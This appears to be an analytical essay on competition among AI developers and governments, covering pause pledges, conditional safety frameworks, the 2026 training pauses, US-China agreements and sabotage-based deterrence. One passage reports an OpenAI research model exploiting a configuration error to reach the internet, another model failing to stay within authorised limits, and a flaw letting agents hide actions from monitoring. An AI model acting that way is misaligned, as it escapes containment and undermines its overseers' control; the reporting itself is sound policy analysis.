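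Hassabis answered like a player in an assurance game, not a prisoner's dilemma. But saying that one would pause is not binding, and a player in a prisoner's dilemma also gains if saying so persuades others to stop. Amodei's preference for a joint pause over a joint race fits either game.

In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that once AI automates AI research, capabilities might advance faster than people can understand or control them. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. They wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed for a deliberate slowdown, but they did not ask for a pause.

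Amodei went further on 12 September in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that democratic governments and industry jointly govern the pace of AI, and that the United States coordinate with China on safety while keeping its controls on chip exports. Anthropic committed to giving evaluators this access without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed within hours, and Hassabis and Elon Musk supported the general direction. According to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), the four biggest laboratories all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

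On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026), Amodei called a complete stop or pause infeasible and undesirable, mainly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. This is consistent with his answer in Davos, where the question assumed that everyone would pause. He asked instead for a law requiring risk assessments, independent audits, evaluators inside the companies and limits on speed. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), which reposts an Axios article, adds that he suggested giving the government power to block training or releases. On the same day, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. Laboratories would have to prove their safeguards before crossing each new threshold.

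The speed limit in Amodei's plan is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors. Developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model that advances the frontier to help develop the next one. Suppose AI could build each new generation in a month, but only with the help of the latest model. A 90-day wait would then cut the number of generations in a year from twelve to about three. If each generation took a year to build, the same wait would slow progress by only a fifth. The rule would therefore have the most effect when progress was fastest. Its real effect would be smaller than these figures suggest, because people and older models could keep working during the wait.

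These leaders are asking for what Hardin called "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon." A developer can sincerely want a rule that binds everyone and still refuse to follow it alone, so how it acts before such a rule exists is a harder test of what it says.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic used to promise that it would pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company dropped this pledge in February 2026. Under the new policy it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This resembles the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which the size of the leader's lead limits how many precautions it can take without being overtaken.

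Other developers had already made their safeguards depend on what rivals do. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind said in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of the measures described there might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

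Such clauses are defensible. If a careless rival has already created a danger, one company's restraint may do little to reduce it, as in "Castle Bravissimo". A conditional promise can also be the right strategy in an assurance game.

A single careless rival may be enough to free every other company from its promise. Suppose a company has five competitors, and each has an independent 20 per cent chance of releasing a dangerous system without proper safeguards. The chance that at least one does so is 67 per cent. If the company then relaxes its own safeguards, it may give the remaining competitors a reason to relax theirs. The company also decides for itself whether the condition for relaxing its safeguards has been met, so its rivals cannot be sure what would make it abandon its promise.

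In June 2026, Anthropic pledged to slow down if every rival did the same. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post by Tech Trenches, called this a promise that Anthropic would never have to keep, because at least one rival would always refuse.

### Pauses, their cost and what rivals did

Developers have nevertheless slowed down without waiting for their competitors to do the same. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic held back a model called Mythos from February to June 2026. Amodei later wrote that the company had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result.

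OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The suspension lasted 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). OpenAI moved training into offline environments, had teams of AI agents try to break out of them, and fixed the flaws the agents found. It resumed training on 1 October. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) that OpenAI also shelved the October release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

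Anthropic then delayed the pretraining of its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long and expensive first stage, in which a model learns from a very large body of data. Amodei said the company wanted better alignment, meaning a model that behaves more as its developers intend. It also wanted stronger protection for the model's weights, the numbers a thief could use to run a copy. He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if not satisfied by January. Anthropic also now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on more capable ones, although safety research is exempt.

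These pauses put the developers at some disadvantage. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei as writing that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead over an American rival, and about an eighth to a quarter of a 6-to-12-month lead over Chinese models. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from work on capabilities to safety and security, and is moving more than 100 other employees. But smaller-scale research continued and will make up some of the lost time.

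The commercial cost is harder to see. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September and two more models on 9 November, and went public on 19 November. Its shares rose about 7 per cent on the morning it announced the delay, but index funds had to buy the stock that day for an unrelated reason, so the rise does not show that investors approved. Tech Trenches also points out that nobody outside the company saw the original training schedule. Anthropic's prospectus of 26 October mentioned a postponement of more than a month. This is the best evidence that a delay took place, because a false statement in a prospectus would carry legal risk.

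Both companies also had selfish reasons to stop. OpenAI had just failed to contain one of its own systems, and Anthropic was protecting model weights that would have given a competitor its lead if stolen. A company that ignored its employees' concerns might also lose people it needs to compete. The Axios article reports that many staff at OpenAI and Anthropic think their most powerful internal models are no longer safe to release, and that some want to stop training new ones.

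Competitors did not stop when one company paused. If OpenAI's suspension lasted 11 days, it began two days before Anthropic released Opus 5.5. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a partisan article hostile to Amodei's proposals, says that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. However, both companies must have prepared these releases well before they knew of any pause. Companies do not publish whether they moved people, computing power or release dates in response, so it is unclear whether rivals deliberately exploited the pause.

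If AI development were a prisoner's dilemma in which each developer chose only once and cared only about winning, no developer would pause voluntarily, but some have. Their pauses are consistent with a race in which the leader gives up part of its lead for safety, or in which a company fixes problems that threaten its own business. A harder test is whether a developer would keep waiting after a less careful rival had overtaken it. The delay to Mythos comes closest to meeting that test, but the estimate of its cost is Amodei's own.

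A pause can influence rivals only if they can see it. OpenAI did not announce that it had resumed training until 23 October, about three weeks after it restarted. Earlier in the year, two safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, had found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched those affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this. Outside evaluators working inside the companies could confirm when training stops and starts, and Anthropic has begun to admit them.

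### How large is the prize for being first?

Being first has so far brought only a short lead. In October 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, had matched the best closed ones after about three months on average. In January 2026 it estimated that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of about seven months since 2023. Both estimates rely on benchmark tests, which may miss differences that matter in practice, and both predate most of the models of 2026. Amodei has more recently described similar gaps.

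If such short leads continue, a developer that goes second will lose some revenue but survive. The case for racing rests on the claim that automated research will make a lead permanent. If each developer's progress depends only on how capable its own systems already are, a company three months behind will reach each level of capability three months after the leader, so faster progress alone will not lengthen the lead.

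If AI made research ten times as fast, a developer three months ahead would have a lead equal to two and a half years of progress at the earlier pace. It might then use that advantage to take customers, buy up scarce chips or disable its rivals' projects, and any of these could turn a temporary lead into a lasting one. Leaks, theft and copying help rivals catch up, and Rendall and colleagues report that some analysts think espionage could make any advantage short-lived.

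Restraint becomes harder as progress accelerates, because a leader that delays for six weeks gives up far more progress once AI does most of the research. Amodei says that current AI cannot achieve full recursive self-improvement but that it may become possible soon. If he is right, companies will lose less progress by practising pauses now than later.

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding doubts that inventing a technology first decides which country becomes dominant. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that technologies with many uses change the balance of power mainly as they spread through an economy. This takes decades and depends on large numbers of people with ordinary engineering skills. Germany led the world in chemistry in the late nineteenth century, but the United States overtook other powers by spreading machine-based manufacturing across many industries.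 Japan led in consumer electronics and memory chips in the 1980s but did not overtake the United States, which was better at using computers throughout its economy.

On Ding's account, a government seeking economic power would do better to train people and help firms adopt AI than to sacrifice safety for a few months' lead. His cases fit AI well as long as people have to learn how to use it, but they are a weaker guide to a system that could do the engineering itself. They also concern economic strength, while a state may fear a sudden military advantage that would matter before the technology had spread. Leaders' belief in such an advantage is enough to start a race, even if it is mistaken.

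### What governments have agreed

President Trump has generally treated AI as a contest to win. Rendall and colleagues quote his slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and his insistence that the United States will stay ahead of China and everyone else. In September he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reports that at a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November, he called the technology almost entirely positive but in need of care, and said that the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of it.

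His administration's main domestic measure is the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's preferred term for AI). Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed it on 29 September and committed to four layers of safety controls and audits. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* notes that the Accord has no penalties and sets no limit on speed, so in Gan's model it does not slow the race.

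CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies in the Accord have since agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They also aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by that second date. Auditors could reveal carelessness that a company would rather hide, and their findings might make a later law easier to enforce. But a company that misses a deadline risks only embarrassment. Eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, the United States had passed no new law to slow AI.

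Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in September to hold a regular dialogue between the United States and China on AI, and agreed on a channel for urgent warnings about AI incidents. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. He also said that one aim of the dialogue was to prevent misunderstandings, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

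According to Bessent, Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement. This addresses a concern of Rendall and colleagues, who fear that an AI race would leave leaders less time to decide in a crisis and push states, especially weaker ones losing ground, to let machines make decisions about nuclear weapons. They cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating a launch.

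A warning channel could stop one country from mistaking an accident involving an AI agent for a deliberate attack. The military agreement may be easy to keep, because neither leader gains much by giving up control over a decision to go to war. But the agreement would be hard to verify, because inspectors could confirm that a human was in the chain of command but not whether that person had time to question the machine's advice.

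Neither agreement limits how fast anyone develops AI. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent says that competition will continue and that American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the American government further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese organisations rent abroad. These controls may lengthen the American lead and so let American companies be more cautious. They also give China a reason to build its own chip industry and to suspect that proposals for joint restraint are meant to keep it behind.

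### Whether a lead is long enough to spend on safety

Amodei hopes that companies and democratic governments can make the risks very small through careful choices. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, writes for the AI Futures Project that this would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China. For example, if making superintelligence safe took five extra years, a country with a lead of 6 to 12 months could slow down for only a tenth to a fifth of that time before its rival caught up, and would need an agreement to get the rest.

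Lifland would therefore pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States was serious, and then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume development only if that failed and China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as possible without losing.

The two men disagree about how much safety work remains and about how China would respond to an American pause. A limited pause would provide some evidence about China's response. A three-month pause would shorten the American lead by at most three months, which is between a quarter and half of the present lead. But the United States would learn little if China responded in secret or waited to see whether the pause lasted.

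### Deterring a rival by threatening sabotage

A state that cannot get an agreement might try to stop a rival by force. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that great powers would sabotage any rival's bid for dominance through AI, first with spying and covert cyberattacks and, if those failed, perhaps by attacking data centres. In their view, no state would make such a bid, knowing it would be sabotaged. They call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction.

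The proposal uses the motive for preventive war as a restraint, and it does not depend on trust. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want states to make the threat of sabotage more stable by clarifying what they would do at each stage and building large data centres away from cities. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* notes that the AI Futures Project has also outlined how a threat against data centres could support cooperation between the United States and China. Sabotage would then be the penalty for breaking an agreement.

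A threat of sabotage has to be very reliable to deter a state when the prize is large. Suppose success is worth 100 to the state that attempts it, and the state would lose 20 in wrecked equipment if it were stopped. The attempt is worthwhile unless the state thinks it has more than an 83 per cent chance of being stopped. If being stopped also meant a wider conflict that raised its total loss to 100, a 50 per cent chance would be enough to deter it. But the state making the threat would suffer in that conflict too, which makes the threat less believable.

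*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (Jason Ross Arnold, 2025) argues that states may be unable to tell how close a rival is to superintelligence. Satellites might not detect a software breakthrough. A state could therefore wait too long for clear evidence, or act on weak evidence and attack an ordinary commercial project. Schelling described the same problem with imperfect systems for warning of missile attacks.

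In a 2025 RAND Corporation critique, *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr doubted that threatening sabotage is comparable to nuclear deterrence. A state that relies on nuclear retaliation can wait until it is certain of an attack, but sabotage has to come before the rival succeeds. Sabotage may also only delay a project whose designers still have their knowledge and copies of their work, so the saboteur might have to attack repeatedly.

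States have sabotaged weapons programmes before, but mostly those of weaker opponents, as when Israel attacked Iraqi and Syrian reactors. An attack on American or Chinese data centres would be an attack on a nuclear power. Covert cyberattacks are less likely to start a war, but they deter less well, because a government that hides its part in an attack cannot easily use it as a warning. The idea is more convincing as a prediction that frightened states would attempt sabotage than as a plan for keeping the peace.

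### Does talk of a race create one?

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that describing AI development as a race is dangerous even if nobody is racing. The description suggests that speed matters more than care and treats other countries as threats, which makes shared risks harder to discuss. It may also persuade a rival to start racing. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh also warned that competitors in an actual race would neglect safety, and that if one side won, power would be concentrated among a few people.

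In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued that supporters of racing underestimate its dangers, including nuclear instability and too little time for safety research to succeed. They also questioned whether the winner could dominate the losers. They concluded that racing is in nobody's interest, because cooperation could secure most of the benefits at much lower risk. With Rendall, they have since added that at most one country can win, and that it may not be the one that started the race.

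This criticism is strongest where the evidence about a rival is weak. In 2024 a US congressional commission called for "a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence, although Rendall and colleagues find that China does not yet appear bent on a race. The original Manhattan Project began from a similar overestimate of Germany. But the competition between companies is real. They release rival models within weeks of each other, and their employees describe intense pressure not to slow down alone. Changing the language would not remove that pressure, though it might make rivals more willing to believe in each other's restraint.

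People who describe AI development as a race can also benefit from doing so. A company that argues regulation would help China may escape rules that would cost it money. In August 2026, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, wrote of the need for actions that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". He may believe this, but the view also suits his company's interests in AI.

Other critics make the same accusation against the companies that ask for a slowdown. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would use rules to keep out smaller ones. He argued that big laboratories can afford the fixed cost of audits, but firms that make many small custom models cannot. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objected that Amodei had thought about how to control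 AI but not about how to control the officials who would have the power to shut it down.

An interested party can still be right about the danger, so these motives do not show whether AI is dangerous or whether a rule would help. The details of a rule are better evidence because they show which firms it would burden. A waiting period that applied only to the most advanced models would burden Anthropic and its closest competitors the most, whereas an audit required of every model would fall harder on small firms. Sacks's objection is therefore much stronger against a broad audit requirement than against the limit on speed.

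Competition may not always reward carelessness. Narayanan and Kapoor point to self-driving cars, where Waymo moved cautiously and prospered while less careful competitors failed after accidents. Amodei thinks a "Race to the Top" can work in a similar way. He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which Anthropic safety practices attracted them, and that those companies then take more interest in those practices.

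The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that Anthropic's rivals copy its precautions but thinks the company's strategy has a serious drawback. Amodei concedes that the strategy works best for the leading company and that being ahead speeds up the whole field, so Anthropic also encourages its rivals to race towards superintelligence. Mowshowitz thinks even the best current precautions are far from adequate.

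Customers can reward safety when they can see which companies are careless and the accidents are small enough to learn from. When a self-driving car crashes, its maker's reputation suffers, but the rest of the industry survives. If an AI catastrophe destroyed the whole market, the careful companies would suffer along with the careless one, and no customers would be left to reward them.
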